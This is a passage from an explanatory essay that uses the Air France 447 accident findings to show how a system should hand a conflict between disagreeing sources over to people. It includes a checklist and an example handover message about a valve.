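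The pilot flying also seems to have acted on two incompatible diagnoses. The warning indicated a stall, which means flying too slowly for the angle of the wings, but the noise and vibration may have made him think the aircraft was going too fast. At times he applied full thrust, as he might for a stall, and at others he reduced thrust and pulled the nose up, as he might for excessive speed. The BEA calls these actions "antagonistic". They show the danger of acting on each side of a conflict in turn, though they don't prove that he believed both diagnoses.

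The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilots told him that they had lost control, didn't understand why and had tried everything. According to the BEA, he needed to ask them what had happened and in what order, but the situation was too urgent. The stall warning misled him further by starting and stopping. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the data on the angle of the wings and the warning went silent. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the data became valid and the warning came back.

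The crew also had less evidence than the computers. The computers measured the angle at which the wings met the air, which would have distinguished a stall from excessive speed, but no instrument displayed it to the pilots. The BEA recommended that regulators consider requiring such an instrument. This partly reversed the usual reason for calling in a person, which is that she has access to something the machine lacks.

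The accident had other causes, including abrupt control movements and a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude, so a better message might not have saved the aircraft. But the accident shows that handing a conflict to people isn't safe in itself, even when they are qualified and notice the conflict at once.

### What to hand over

The BEA lists four conditions a crew needs to diagnose a speed problem. The signs must be conspicuous, the cockpit must display information about the fault, the crew must have memorised the first actions to take, and something must help them understand the situation. On flight 447, the loudest sign was the autopilot alarm. The cockpit messages listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust control, but none indicated that the airspeeds disagreed.

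From these failures one can work out what a handover should include:

- **The conflict itself:** which sources disagree, about what, and since when. A list of consequences leaves the recipient to work backwards.
- **What is safe for now:** what has already been done to limit the danger, what to do while investigating, and how much time there is.
- **What has been tried:** every check and every change of source, in order, so that the recipient doesn't repeat a check or mistake its effects for a new fault.
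- **What depends on the answer:** which conclusions rest on a disputed report and which don't.
- **Who decides:** on flight 447, the captain left for his rest without formally naming his deputy in front of both co-pilots. He had implicitly chosen the less experienced one, but after the autopilot disconnected the other took the lead without any explicit transfer of command.

When time is short, a pilot needs to hear the safe action first, while an engineer with an hour to spare can start with the conflict. Naming the sources matters more than giving a single probability. If the engineer hears only that the valve has a 50% chance of being open, she won't know there is a gauge to test and a witness to question.

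For the valve, a program could send this:

> The gauge on valve 12 has read "shut" since 09:10. Marco Ruiz reported at 09:25 that the valve is open. Both are usually right. Work on the joint has stopped and must not restart until you have looked at the valve stem. Until then, treat the pipe as full of water. The pump and the power supply are unaffected. Nobody has tested the gauge or asked Ruiz which valve he saw. You decide whether the job goes ahead.
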